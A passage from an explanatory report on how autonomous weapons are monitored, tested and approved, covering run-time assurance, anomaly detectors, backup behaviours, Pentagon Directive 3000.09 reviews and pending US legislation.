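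Checking sensor health might have helped on the USS Gettysburg, where the operators did not know that their identification equipment was failing. A crew can test this equipment by interrogating a friendly aircraft whose position they already know. However, self-tests find only the kinds of faults that their designers anticipated.

Counting is reliable for ammunition and less so for targets. The launcher tracks how many missiles it has left, but a radar may count two drones as one if they fly close together.

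### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance centres on a monitor that can take control from the rest of the system. Engineers use this method when a controller is too complicated to prove safe. The complex controller proposes an action, such as a turn, and a simpler monitor, which engineers can test thoroughly, predicts the action's result. A switching rule then either lets the action through or starts a backup behaviour, such as flying back to the middle of the permitted area.

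The monitor must intervene while the backup can still keep the munition inside the boundary. Suppose a munition can still turn back before it reaches the boundary. The monitor allows the controller's next move only if the munition could still turn back afterwards, and otherwise it starts the turn at once. The munition then never crosses the boundary, whatever the controller outputs, even if the controller is a neural network that nobody understands. This assumes that the measured position is correct, that the prediction allows for wind and delays, and that the backup works.

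*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions of the method. Some monitors compare measurements with a formula, while others project the vehicle's path to check whether it will break a limit. Some versions switch to a backup controller, and others change the proposed command just enough to make it acceptable. A backup may only get the vehicle out of danger, or it may be a simpler controller that can finish the mission.

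The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems describes run-time assurance as a deterministic "wrapper" around the software under test. Testers can use the same wrapper for different controllers, and they can try riskier manoeuvres because the wrapper will rescue the vehicle. The drawbacks include extra computing, more software to verify and the difficulty of defining a safety boundary with many dimensions. A monitor can enforce only limits that it can compute, such as keeping a munition out of a mapped village, so the department's claim that run-time assurance "ensures the ethical deployment" of autonomous systems is too strong. For example, a monitor cannot enforce "do not attack people who are surrendering".

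### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best-known example of run-time assurance is in fighter aircraft, where the pilot is the complex controller. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control just before the aircraft would crash.

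The collision avoidance system finds the aircraft's position by GPS and looks up the terrain ahead in a digital database. It recovers by rolling the aircraft upright and pulling up. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* says the recovery starts "at the last instant". This is deliberate, as one of the design rules Air Combat Command lists is that the system should activate only when it has to. Pilots who regularly fly low would probably switch off a system that kept interrupting them. They can also override it, according to Defence Blog.

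A rough calculation shows how late the computer can start a recovery. A jet diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres a second loses 125 metres of height every second. If it takes 1.5 seconds to roll upright, it loses about 190 metres, and it loses roughly another 210 in a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. The recovery must therefore start at least 400 metres above the ground, plus a margin for errors. Over a 30-degree slope, a position error of 300 metres makes the computer's figure for the height of the ground wrong by about 170 metres, which could easily use up the margin.

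Testers at Edwards Air Force Base flew an F-16 with Auto GCAS for 141 hours and made about 1,600 automatic recoveries, Air and Space Forces Magazine reported. If all the recoveries succeeded and were independent, they would support a failure rate below about 0.2 per cent. The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in September 2014. Within four months it had saved two pilots, the first during a steep strafing attack, according to a later article in the magazine. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes how the system saved a foreign trainee who lost consciousness during a manoeuvre in May 2016.

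Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The counts are undated and probably come from different years. They also leave out unnecessary recoveries and crashes that the system failed to prevent. The laboratory claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes, but it helped develop the system, so the estimate is not independent. Even so, a dozen rescued pilots are good evidence that a simple monitor can safely take control from a much more capable controller.

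Weapons can use the same method to enforce limits on area, because a no-fire sector can be marked on a map much like a mountain. The method works poorly for choosing targets. It works for avoiding the ground because the ground is mapped and doesn't move, climbing is nearly always safe, and no pilot wants to hit the ground. A weapon has no map of which radar tracks are hostile, and for some weapons every available fallback action is dangerous.

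### Detectors for unusual data

For target recognition, the monitor must detect when the sensor data are too unlike the training data for the classifier to be trusted. The easiest way is to flag any object for which the classifier's highest confidence score is below a threshold. This fails when the classifier gives a wrong answer a high score, as the simple speed classifier described earlier did with a helicopter. A review by Hodge and colleagues cites a comparison of several detectors of this general type, in which none did best on every data set, but using the highest score alone did best overall.

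Other detectors measure how far an input is from the training data. If the objects in the speed classifier's training data flew at 5 to 35 metres a second, a helicopter flying at 60 is 25 metres a second faster than the nearest example, and the detector flags it. Comparing images pixel by pixel works badly because a slight shift of the camera changes nearly every pixel, so detectors usually compare the features that the classifier extracts from each image. But if the classifier never learned to recognise rotor blades, a helicopter's features may be close to those of a drone.

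Developers can also train several classifiers and flag any object that the classifiers label differently. But classifiers trained on the same recordings may all make the same mistake. Five versions of the speed classifier, for example, would all label the helicopter a drone. Hodge and colleagues consider common versions of this method inadequate for most safety-critical uses at run time.

Checks against physics or another sensor are more independent. If the radar measures an object's distance as 2 km and the object spans 5 thousandths of a radian in the camera image, it is about 10 metres across, far too large for a small drone. The weapon can reject it without identifying it. This check works only if the object is visible to the camera, and it cannot distinguish between two drones of the same size.

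Hodge and colleagues do not give an overall detection rate, and results depend heavily on which unusual examples researchers choose. Detectors have much more trouble with objects that resemble the training data than with obviously strange ones. These difficult cases matter most for a weapon, since a civilian quadcopter looks far more like a military one than a weather balloon does. Wrong labels in the training data also make detectors worse. When researchers ran 20 detectors on classifiers trained with such errors, many could not distinguish unusual images from ordinary ones that the classifier had misclassified.

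A detector may also react to differences that are irrelevant to the task. Hodge and colleagues mention a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling can make its network very uncertain. They add that few papers report how long a detector takes to run, and fewer still give the worst-case time, which designers of a ship's gun would need.

US Navy and Air Force researchers tested a detector on radar images of military vehicles. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, trained 50 copies of a network to recognise ten types of vehicle from simulated images with added noise. Their detector measured how far the network's features for a new image were from those for the nearest training example. They set the threshold so that it would flag about 1 per cent of images like those in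 training. Four of the networks gave these results:

| Test images | Share flagged as unusual | Share classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1.3–1.6% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, at a similar radar angle | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, at a steeper radar angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of small objects, and random noise | 100% | No correct class |

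The detector flagged everything that was obviously not a radar image of a vehicle. On other images, its flags predicted the networks' mistakes poorly. It flagged more of the noise-free simulated images than of the real ones at a similar angle, although the networks classified the simulated ones more accurately. Among the images from a steeper angle, the network with the most images flagged (96 per cent) also classified the most correctly (81 per cent). That set had only 114 images of two vehicle types, so its figures are less certain.

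On the 1,345 real images at a similar angle, the flags were somewhat informative. The best of the four networks classified 92 per cent of unflagged images correctly and 78 per cent of flagged ones. A weapon that held fire on every flagged image would have avoided 96 errors but lost 336 correct identifications, and it would still have made 76 errors on unflagged images.

One possible reason is that these networks learn the wrong features. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) cites an experiment with real images from the same source, in which a classifier's accuracy fell from 98 to 33 per cent after researchers removed the background. A detector that relies on the background might flag a familiar tank in an unfamiliar field, or accept an unfamiliar vehicle in a familiar field.

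An alternative is to predict directly whether the system will perform badly. Hobbs and colleagues did this on a small satellite whose neural network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. Before launch, they fitted a statistical model to simulations to estimate, from the network's internal activity, whether the network would meet both requirements. In orbit, the satellite missed the pointing requirement after about 1,250 seconds because it had to turn away from the Sun. The model's prediction had started to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes earlier.

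The measure of unusual data stayed low throughout, so a detector for unusual data would probably have given no warning. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one event, and the network was right to turn away. The researchers did not fully analyze the component that can override the network, leaving that for later work. A monitor on a ship's gun would also have to give its warning within seconds.

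### How many alarms are true

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if the conditions it looks for are rare. Suppose a weapon's sensors produce 10,000 tracks, of which 1 per cent are outside the operating envelope. The detector catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest:

| | Outside the envelope | Inside the envelope | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
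| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms are true, or about 16 per cent. In general, the share is

true share = q × s / (q × s + (1 − q) × f)

where q is the share of tracks outside the envelope, s is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of normal tracks that it wrongly flags. To make half the alarms true, developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to just under 1 per cent without missing any more of the unusual tracks.

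If two detectors make mistakes independently, requiring both to raise an alarm reduces false alarms from 495 to about 25, and 78 per cent of alarms are true. But the detectors then miss about 10 unusual tracks instead of 5. If an alarm from either detector is enough, they miss almost none but raise about 965 false alarms. Detectors that share a camera or training data will not make mistakes independently, so combining them helps less.

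The 5 per cent false-alarm rate is optimistic for difficult images. Researchers often report the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95 per cent, as *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) does for unexpected objects on roads. *MARVEL* (2026) compared methods on photographs of skin lesions, and three existing ones averaged 45, 64 and 82 per cent on this measure. At 45 per cent, the weapon would raise 4,455 false alarms alongside 95 true ones. Some researchers instead count normal inputs as the positives. If the 45 per cent was calculated that way, the weapon would raise 495 false alarms but catch only 55 of the 100 unusual tracks. Skin lesions are very different from radar tracks, but either result is a good reason to ask for evidence before assuming a 5 per cent rate.

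A group of alarms is more informative than a single alarm. If a detector normally flags 5 tracks in 100 and suddenly flags 20, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance unless the tracks are related, as in a flock of birds. Fog may have come in, or a sensor may be failing. The crew could then switch to a stricter mode without working out which alarms were true.

A detector can still greatly reduce failures if the weapon holds fire at every alarm. In the earlier example, 2 per cent of engagements fell outside the envelope and half of those failed, for an overall failure rate of 1.1 per cent. A detector with the performance in the table cuts this to about 0.14 per cent, but the weapon also refuses 5 per cent of valid engagements. The 0.14 per cent figure assumes that everything outside the envelope looks unusual. If half of these engagements involve familiar objects, such as the base's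 own quadcopters, and the detector catches only 5 per cent of those, the failure rate falls only to about 0.6 per cent.

### Checking the decision

Familiar-looking data can also lead to a bad decision, so some researchers check the decision itself. *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check for drones that search for missing people. When a drone finds a possible clue, such as a red mitten, a language model judges whether it is relevant and proposes where to search next. A separate program then estimates how likely the person is to be in that area, based on the last sighting, the time since then and the terrain. It accepts the plan, rejects it or sends it to a human, using looser thresholds when its estimate is uncertain.

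The researchers ran these checks on ten invented or partly historical missions. When the clue was close to the last sighting, the program accepted 53 per cent of the plans, sent 43 per cent to a human and rejected 5 per cent. When the clue was far away, it rejected 44 per cent. These figures show that the program responds to distance and terrain. The researchers did not compare its decisions with a correct answer for each plan, so the figures do not show how often it was right.

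Approvals rose when the program first updated its estimate with the location of the clue. This makes sense if the clue, a mitten, belongs to the missing child. But the program updates its estimate only because the language model has judged the clue relevant. If the model is wrong, its error also distorts the estimate that is supposed to check it. Designers of a weapon could easily make the same mistake by checking a target against a map of enemy positions based partly on the output of the weapon's own classifier.

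The language model took about 12 seconds, and the checks then took between 3 seconds and a minute, depending on the size of the search area. A munition that searches for hours could probably wait that long, but a gun with seven seconds to stop a missile could not.

### Choosing a backup behaviour

Once a monitor has detected a problem, the weapon has to do something else, and even continuing to search or doing nothing has consequences. The choices look very different for a munition that searches a wide area and for a gun that defends a ship:

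| Backup | Loitering munition | Ship's gun under missile attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Usually safe, though the target may escape | The missile may hit the ship |
| Hand over to a person | Possible if the radio link works | Usually too slow |
| Narrow the target set | Attack only types of radar that civilians do not use | Fire only at very fast, low objects heading for the ship |
| Self-neutralise | Ends the danger but uses up the munition | Leaves the ship without its gun |

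The difference is clearer with numbers from the alarm example, in which 16 per cent of alarms are true. Suppose that every true alarm on the ship is a friendly jet with two people aboard, and every false one is a missile that would kill 40 sailors on average if the gun held fire. Firing at flagged tracks then kills an average of 0.16 × 2, or about 0.3, friendly people per alarm, while holding fire kills 0.84 × 40, or about 34. For the munition, suppose a true alarm is a van with four civilians and a false one is an enemy truck. Attacking then kills an average of 0.16 × 4, or 0.64, civilians per alarm, while holding fire only lets a truck escape that someone may find again later. Designers who copy a backup from one weapon to another may therefore get someone killed. These sums cannot settle whether an attack is lawful, however, and peacetime crews face far fewer missiles than the example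 assumes.

People can die when a defensive gun does not fire. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx gun was in standby mode and never fired.

Handing over to a person works only if that person has enough time and information to decide. Designers also have to choose what the weapon does if nobody answers, because an enemy who jams the sensors may also jam the radio. The munition should not attack if it gets no answer, while the ship's crew would have to choose the gun's response before an attack begins.

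Narrowing the target set is often a good compromise for defensive weapons. When fog blocks the camera, the base-defence system could stop using its learned classifier and fire only at objects that meet a strict rule for speed and direction. It would miss some drones but still engage the most obvious threats. This narrower mode needs its own tests because a strict rule doesn't exclude every friendly aircraft. The Tornado that a Patriot shot down in 2003 fitted the computer's criteria for a missile.

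A self-neutralising munition makes itself harmless, for example by disabling its fuze or destroying itself over empty ground. The amended mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons already allows at most 10 per cent of remotely delivered anti-personnel mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days. The mines must also have a backup that deactivates them, so that no more than one in 1,000 can still work as a mine after 120 days. A similar standard for loitering munitions would give testers a maximum failure rate to test against.

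Self-neutralising works much better for firm limits, such as the end of the permitted time, than for limits monitored by a detector with frequent false alarms. If a munition checks its surroundings once a minute for an hour and each check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. Almost every munition would destroy itself because of a false alarm. Holding fire is a better response to uncertain readings because the munition can check again.

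An enemy may also trigger the backup deliberately. If munitions destroy themselves when they lose their position, a cheap jammer can bring down a whole group. Designers could let the munition fly on for a few minutes without satellite positioning, but it would then need a wider margin from the boundary. They would also have to test the backup under jamming, because a backup that works only when nothing else is wrong gives little protection.

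## Approving a weapon for fielding

After the tests, the United States uses several reviews, rather than a single certificate, to decide whether troops may use the weapon. Testers report how well it works, safety engineers examine how it could hurt the wrong people, and lawyers check whether its intended use is legal. For some autonomous weapons, three senior Pentagon officials also carry out a policy review. Each group can narrow the operating envelope before the weapon reaches a crew.

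| Review | Who decides | Main evidence | Limits they can attach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Service testers, and the Pentagon's operational test office for programmes it oversees | Trials and simulations | Conditions in which the weapon performs well enough |
| Safety | A service safety board and the official who accepts the remaining risk | Hazard analysis, software checks and safety tests | Interlocks, no-fire sectors and handling rules |
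| Law | Military lawyers | The design, the test results and the intended use | Permitted targets and settings |
| Policy | Three senior Pentagon officials | The other reviews, training and plans for monitoring | The missions and surroundings that the approval covers |

A weapon can pass one review and fail another. An interceptor that stops every drone but drops burning debris on the base would do well in the operational tests and badly with the safety board. A service can field a weapon despite a poor report from the operational test office, but the three policy officials can stop the weapons they review.

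### The safety review

Safety engineers look for ways a weapon could accidentally kill people or destroy property. For US autonomous weapons, they have to follow Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's standard for system safety. They list the hazards, estimate how severe and how probable each one is, and reduce the risks as far as they reasonably can. Any remaining risk then needs an official's acceptance.

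On the standard's example scale, a hazard that could kill someone is a high risk if its probability over the life of an item is one in 1,000 or more, a serious risk if it is between one in 1,000 and one in a million, and a medium risk if it is below one in a million. A programme manager can accept a medium risk, but only the service's top acquisition official can accept a high one.

For the invented base-defence system, the obvious hazard is a missile fired at a crewed helicopter. Suppose testers fly helicopters past the system 299 times, with dummy missiles in the launcher, and it never fires. This rules out only failure rates above 1 per cent per encounter, and a launcher may have many encounters in its life. The risk stays high on trial evidence alone, so the top official must either accept it or insist on more protection.

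The standard favours protection that doesn't depend on people. Engineers should first try to design a hazard out, then add safety devices, then warnings, and rely on procedures and training last. The base-defence system does badly by this standard because it relies on a person to check for helicopters. A safety board could require a receiver that blocks firing when it detects a transponder signal, though this would not protect crews who had switched their transponders off.

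The standard also grades software by how much control it has over dangerous hardware. The strictest grade is for software that can cause a fatal accident before anyone can intervene. Engineers have to analyse that software's requirements, design and code as well as test it. This analysis works well for hand-written rules, but reading a learned classifier's code reveals little about what the weapon will attack.

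AI now writes some of the code too. A Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026 requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers must also record the models and significant datasets they used to write or test the software. This record could help a safety board notice, for example, that the same model wrote a program and its tests, and so may have made the same mistake in both.

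### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policy. Every American autonomous weapon needs this legal review, including those exempt from the separate policy review.

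Lawyers first ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature. An interceptor with an ordinary warhead would pass easily. The review of a rifle could more or less end there, because a soldier will decide whom to shoot. An autonomous weapon's software makes part of that decision, so the lawyers also need to know how often it mistakes a protected object for a target, and in which conditions. They cannot work this out from the design of a learned classifier, so they have to rely on the testers.

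A legal review's approval covers only the stated use. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol ties the review to what the state expects the weapon's normal use to be at the time. Lawyers might approve the base-defence system for attacking uncrewed aircraft from a surveyed site with no crewed aircraft nearby. If a commander then moves the launcher to a city airport, or engineers load software that attacks motorcycles, the approval no longer applies. Even within the stated use, an approved weapon can be used illegally, so the commander still has to judge whether arming it on a given day is lawful.

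The law sets no acceptable error rate. One legal office might accept a weapon that misidentifies one civilian vehicle in 100, and another might reject a weapon that misidentifies one in 10,000. Outsiders can rarely compare these judgements, because the protocol does not oblige states to publish their reviews.

Britain ratified the protocol, so Article 36 binds it. The ministry's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) says that military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre review new weapons at several stages of a purchase. In 2024 the ministry added a directive on AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, under which its main organisations appoint a senior officer responsible for the technology. British developers must also argue in a written safety case that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

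The American policy review names the officials involved and lists the weapons that are exempt, and the British procedure has no public equivalent. This makes it easier for outsiders to see who is responsible for a decision under the American rules. However, the British procedure requires a safety case, in which developers must explain why their evidence is enough. They may never have to explain this if they only need a set of separate approvals.

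### The two senior reviews

Directive 3000.09 adds a policy review to the tests, safety checks and legal review that every American weapon needs. Three officials must all approve the weapon before formal development, and three must do so again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. A working group of lawyers, testers, AI specialists and military planners supports them.

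They have different things to verify at each stage:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations show that the weapon, training and procedures allow it |
| Time and area | The design keeps engagements within the limits commanders intend, or makes the weapon break off or ask | No separate check |
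| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use take account of it | No separate check |
| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Correcting faults | No separate check | Tests show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough |
| Monitoring | No separate check | Someone is watching for changes in surroundings, data and use |
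| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the full review |

The lack of checks on time, area and non-targets before fielding is a weakness. The directive's general policy still requires tests to cover time and area, but only weapons that the department both develops and fields must go through both reviews. If the department buys a finished munition from a foreign manufacturer, officials apparently need to apply only the list for fielding, which does not specifically require them to ask how far the munition may search.

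The amount of testing has to match the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. A system that could shoot down an airliner therefore needs stronger evidence than one that could at worst hit another drone. The Department of Defense directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for work towards minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it gives no figures itself.

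The officials also have to verify that weapons with AI are consistent with the department's ethical principles and its responsible-AI strategy. This may be hard to do well. Four of the ten project officials whom GAO surveyed in 2026 said their requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets, according to KJZZ. The division that helps to teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, and GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

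### Exemptions and the waiver

Four classes of weapon can skip the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which their owners intend them to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects during a sudden or massed attack;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels by attacking objects;
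- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as a jammer that disables drones.

The base-defence system belongs to the second class. It attacks drones, the crew watches it, and it protects a base with people on it. The department would only have to document this, before development and again before fielding. If a commander later wanted the system to attack trucks outside the base, that use would need specific approval.

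There are good reasons for the exemption. Navies have decades of experience with defensive guns, incoming attacks leave a person little time to choose each target, and the weapons fire at whatever comes towards them instead of searching a wide area. Soldiers may also die during a long review if they have no other protection against drones.

The directive's term for objects, "materiel targets", presumably includes aircraft with people inside. The Patriots that shot down two friendly jets in 2003 were defensive weapons of roughly the exempt kind. Their crews were supervising them but did not prevent the shootdowns, because they trusted the computer. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, but three senior officials do not have to check the assumption behind the exemption, which is that the weapon's surroundings are simple.

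In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials involved may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior reviews for a weapon that is not exempt. The directive does not define urgent need or set an expiry date for a waiver. As the directive is worded, a weapon that receives a waiver must still be tested and reviewed for legality.

Allowing waivers is reasonable in a war in which an enemy introduces a new weapon every few months, but each waiver would be safer with an end date and a narrower operating envelope for the weapon. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces legislative text that would add notification requirements for these waivers to the US Code. Notification would help Congress notice if waivers became routine, though it would not itself limit them.

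### "Ensure" or "sufficient confidence"

The original 2012 directive required testing, training and doctrine to "ensure" that autonomous weapons work as anticipated. Since 2023, these measures have only had to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will. The new wording covers how weapons perform against an adaptive enemy, whether they stay within the intended time and area, and whether they are robust enough to minimise failures.

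Critics can reasonably read this as a lower standard. No number defines "sufficient", and the officials who decide what is sufficient belong to the same department that wants the weapon. A team with 299 successful trials and a team with 2,995 could both claim sufficient confidence, though the second can rule out failure rates a tenth as high. A team behind schedule would have an obvious reason to stop at 299.

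Defenders of the new wording can answer that no amount of testing ensures anything about a weapon in war, so the old wording required something testers could not deliver, and officials had to either ignore it or approve nothing. The change may also mean less than it seems, because the directive's chapter on testing still uses "to ensure" for much the same requirement. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the update, called it "not a major policy change" and said the department wanted to clarify its language. He also pointed out that the directive prohibits no particular weapon.

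The defenders are right about what tests can show, and the new wording is more accurate than the old. But "sufficient confidence" will be no easier to enforce unless officials write down in advance how much confidence they need, for which kind of error and in which conditions. For the base-defence system, they could require 95 per cent confidence that it fires at fewer than one in 1,000 helicopters in clear weather.

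Advocates and experts who spoke to Breaking Defense about the 2023 text liked it because they thought its flow chart and new working group would help programme managers get through the procedure, and that it imposed no major new limits on development. Whether people see this as an advantage will depend on whether they want more or fewer autonomous weapons.

### How many weapons have gone through review

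The public doesn't know whether any weapon has undergone the senior review. In March 2019, over six years after the directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In October 2023, nine months after the directive was updated, the Pentagon was still not discussing its reviews publicly.

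The US military had autonomous weapons in 2019 despite the figure of zero, but its defensive guns and missiles were exempt from the review, and so were its semi-autonomous drones. Judging by that figure, the review seems to have had little direct effect on which weapons the military bought in those six years. It may have had an indirect effect if programme managers designed weapons to stay within the exemptions.

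The 2025 defence authorisation act requires the Pentagon to report to the defence committees every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, so Congress should by now know more than the public does. The Pentagon could publish the number of reviews, approvals, refusals and waivers without naming a weapon, and an enemy would learn very little from it. If 40 reviews had led to no refusals, for example, the public would learn much more about the procedure from that figure than from the procedure's wording.

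### The revision ordered in June 2026

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which President Trump issued in June, gave the defense secretary until 3 September 2026 to update the directive. According to CSIS, the update is supposed to keep the rules current as AI changes rapidly. Small Wars Journal (2026) adds that the yearly reviews that follow should ensure autonomous weapons respect the chain of command.

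The Pentagon appears not to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The 2023 text is therefore the latest known rule, although the Pentagon may have finished a revision without releasing it. The 2024 defence authorisation act requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, so members of Congress may see a new text before the public does.

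The debate in Washington is about whether the revision will loosen the rules. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid update could put American and allied troops at risk, and asked how the department would reduce the danger if the new rules sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. The administration's stated aims don't settle the matter, because the department could update the rules for new AI by requiring new kinds of tests or by requiring fewer tests.

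The Pentagon has also tried to remove limits set by suppliers. A company that licenses an AI model can forbid certain uses in the contract, which restricts a weapon much as an official's approval might. But a new department policy requires vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic in February and March after the company refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

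The department's position has some merit, since elected governments rather than companies usually decide how a military fights. But "any lawful use" covers far more conditions than testing does. A supplier that knows its model fails in certain conditions has a sound technical reason to rule out using it there, whatever one thinks of the supplier's politics.

Weapons like the invented base-defence system may get their own faster approval route. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected version of a memo in November 2026 meant to reform the Pentagon's lengthy approval processes for counter-drone weapons. These weapons are urgently needed, and many are already exempt from the senior reviews, so any time saved is likely to come from purchasing, testing or the other approvals.

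### Bills in Congress

On 8 June 2026, Senator Adam Schiff introduced S. 4697, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate), which would turn much of the Pentagon's 2023 directive into law and tighten parts of it. If the bill became law, the Pentagon could no longer rewrite those requirements on its own, as it can now.

The bill keeps the two senior reviews and the exemption for base defence. But if the area where a system may fire includes densely populated places or essential civilian infrastructure, the officials would have to certify that the system can tell military targets from civilians in cluttered surroundings. A single village inside the base-defence system's zone might not count as densely populated, but a power station would probably be essential infrastructure. The exemption would then depend on the surroundings as well as the weapon, which seems a clear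 improvement.

The bill would also narrow the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. The directive exempts a weapon from the senior reviews if nobody intends it to have an autonomous mode, but the bill would require that it lack the capability altogether. A drone that can choose its own targets after a change in its software settings would therefore need the reviews, even if its owners promised never to use that setting.

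Other provisions also concern the operating envelope. Testers would have to include realistic civilian presence and behaviour in their tests. An uncrewed weapon that lost its communications could not select new targets by itself. The commander accountable for a weapon would exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over the use of force. This wording is more demanding than the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment".

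The requirements in Schiff's bill apply only to weapons that use AI to generate, prioritise, recommend or engage targets. A close-in gun that follows hand-written rules might be exempt, even in the middle of a city. The Patriot failures of 1991 and 2003 involved no machine learning, so the bill might well have done nothing to prevent them.

S. 4697 went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, which does not seem to have acted on it. The committee instead put its own rules into its version of the annual defence authorisation bill, S. 4784, which it finished marking up two days after Schiff introduced S. 4697. According to the Arms Control Association, those rules largely follow a separate bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. They would write the directive's review procedure into law, set criteria for testing, and create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.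 They would also make the much-reduced operational test office responsible for ensuring that these weapons function as anticipated, restoring the word that the Pentagon dropped in 2023.

The House passed its version of the defence bill by 216 to 212 on 22 July. The Senate has not taken up S. 4784 since a vote to proceed failed on 14 July, and committee staff are negotiating a compromise, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). All these bills, including Schiff's, expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Reed is in line to lead the Senate committee, so the Reed and Coons rules have a fair chance of returning even if they fail this year.

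### An assurance case for the base

Separate reviews can leave gaps between them. The testers may assume that the crew keeps helicopters away, while the crew's trainers assume that the system recognises helicopters. An assurance case makes such assumptions visible by setting out a claim, the conditions in which it holds, and the evidence for it. A short one for the base-defence system, with invented results, might look like this:

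| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The armed system will very rarely fire at a crewed aircraft |
| Conditions | The surveyed site, a trained crew, 30-minute armed periods, a working radio link to air traffic controllers, and the tested version of the software |
| Evidence on the airspace | No crewed aircraft entered the zone in 299 trial periods |
| Evidence on the crew | The crew disarmed the system in time in all 59 drills with an approaching aircraft |
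| Evidence on the system | It never fired in 299 helicopter passes with dummy missiles |
| Weakest link | The radio link to the controllers |

The system fires at a crewed aircraft only if one enters the zone, the crew fails to disarm in time, and the software takes it for a drone. With 95 per cent confidence in each case, the evidence puts these probabilities below 1 per cent, 5 per cent and 1 per cent. If the failures are independent, the risk in one armed period is at most

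0.01 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000005

or one in 200,000. Each limit has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so the confidence that all three hold together may be as low as 85 per cent. A system armed around the clock has 17,520 half-hour periods in a year, which makes the yearly risk at most about 9 per cent.

But the failures are probably not independent. The controllers use the same radio to keep aircraft out and to warn the crew. If the radio breaks, a helicopter is more likely to enter, and the crew is less likely to know about it. In the worst case, aircraft enter only when the radio is down and the crew misses every one of them. The limit then rises to

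0.01 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.0001

per period, or nearly two helicopters a year. The Tornado crew in 2003 died partly because of this kind of weakness, since the Patriot battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived.

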